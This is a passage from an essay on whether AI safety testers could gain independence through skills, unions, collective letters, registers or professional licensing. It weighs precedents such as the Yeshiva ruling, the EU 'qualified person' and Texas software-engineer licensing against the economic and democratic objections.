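Until licences exist, staff have to get power from elsewhere, most obviously from their skills. Brookings' *Researchers United* (2025), by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have more power over AI than their chief executives do, because so few people can do the work. An accomplished technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were receiving packages of $5 million or more a year. The author suggests that staff could use this power to win a representative on the board or a formal council that advises executives.

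The argument applies best to people who build models, because a company may fall behind if it loses its best ones. Losing its most stubborn tester may instead let it launch sooner. The essay accepts that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets and that others replace those who resign. High pay can also make employees less willing to use their power, as Derber's account of professionals trading control for privileges would predict. An elected director might not help safety staff either. Glass.ai estimates that they make up about 3% of the workforce at four large developers, and most of the others own shares that rise with successful launches.

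A union gives staff power that doesn't depend on any one person's fame. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's links with the Israeli military and to its decision that February to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. But when British law compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. Staff may therefore win recognition without gaining a right to negotiate over what their company builds.

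Under American law, safety staff's claim to a union could weaken as they gain authority over release decisions. In 1980, the Supreme Court decided that professors at Yeshiva University had no protected right to bargain collectively, because they effectively ran its academic affairs and so counted as managers. A head of safety who could stop a launch might well count as a manager too.

Unions could still do a lot to limit a company's control over safety staff's careers. A contract could provide for separate promotion panels, let staff keep some unvested shares after a dismissal and send disputed dismissals to an outside arbitrator. These are ordinary subjects for bargaining. A tester with such a contract would have less to fear from her vice-president, even if the union never discussed the models themselves.

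Collective letters are quicker, and signatories can write about anything. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, was about the speed of AI development. A letter's effect depends on what its signatories can do if the company ignores it. The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023 could threaten to leave together, but the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter could not.

Even when employees win a concession with a protest letter, the company may later withdraw it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its pledge on weapons and surveillance, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. A profession with its own code could have held its members to the pledge after Google dropped it.

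### Registers and licences

A state can start with something weaker than a licence. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency on a public register and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Companies could use the register to find auditors, and complaints would be collected in one place. But being listed wouldn't show that an auditor is competent. The register would also cover only outside auditors, so a tester inside an AI company would benefit only indirectly, if her company hired an auditor who listened to her.

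Many proposals for licensing AI would license companies or models. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable systems and be able to withdraw those licences. A company licence gives managers a reason to obey the regulator, but it strengthens the safety staff only if its conditions mention them, for example by requiring the company to employ a qualified person who must approve each release.

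European medicines law requires a drug manufacturer to have a "qualified person", with a prescribed education and practical experience, who certifies each batch before the company can sell it. She is often an employee, but the authorities can suspend her if she fails in her duties. Managers can replace her only with someone who meets the same requirements and faces the same penalty. The arrangement needs only a few people per company, not a whole licensed occupation. But she checks each batch against specifications that a regulator has approved. An equivalent at an AI company could certify that staff had carried out the required tests and reported every run, but somebody else would first have to decide which tests to require.

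Licensing every individual would be much harder. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national licensing exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the organisers withdrew it in 2019. Most software engineers could work without a licence, so they had little reason to get one. AI safety is also a very small field. If a licensing body cost $4 million a year and charged only the 373 people in Glass.ai's count, each would owe nearly $11,000 a year. The companies could easily pay these fees, but they would then be funding a body meant to protect staff from their employers.

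### Objections to a safety profession

Larson's theory suggests that a licensed occupation would serve its own interests, and economists have some evidence for this. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who didn't. The Obama administration reviewed the research in 2015 and found that most studies hadn't shown licensing to improve quality or safety, though it cautioned that quality is hard to measure. Safety staff with a monopoly on testing could call for more tests because they would be paid to run them. But AI companies have a much larger financial interest in less testing, and at present nothing comparable balances it.

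Closing the occupation would keep out people it needs. Many useful findings about AI models come from self-taught hackers and from academics in other fields, and OpenAI could use the aviation and nuclear experience that David Robinson found it lacked. An exam written by today's AI safety researchers would test what those researchers already know. Freidson recalls that professions also once excluded people by treating religion, class, gender and race as evidence of good character. After a 1910 report called for higher standards in American medical schools, five of the seven schools for Black doctors closed. A safety profession could reduce the risk of shutting people out by requiring a license only for the final certification and leaving research and testing open to anyone.

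An exam also requires agreed answers. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers around 2000, partly because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. AI safety is younger and changes faster. An exam written in 2024 might have treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk comparable to hacking, as OpenAI's framework did until 2025, and candidates who doubted this would have had to give the expected answer. A mistaken consensus is worse in a licensed profession because dissenters can lose their right to work. For now it would be safer to license people on conduct, such as recording every run and disclosing conflicts of interest, because researchers who disagree about the science can still agree on rules like these.

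The democratic objection to professional autonomy is that it would move decisions about public risk from executives, who answer at least to shareholders and courts, to unelected specialists who answer mainly to one another. Doctors can reply that their patients consent to treatment, but people who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack have not agreed to the risk. Freidson's theory partly answers this objection, because a profession holds its powers from the state, and a legislature can attach conditions to them or take them back. He also found that such changes come slowly, even when the public can see a profession falling short of its claims.

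The objection is much stronger against letting testers choose the 20% line than against letting them report how often the model crossed it, because choosing the line means deciding how much danger other people should bear. A legislature or regulator could set the line and leave the counting to the testers. The two disputed runs show that setting and counting are hard to separate. Anyone who decides whether a run on a badly configured network counts is measuring the model, but is also slightly influencing how much risk to accept.
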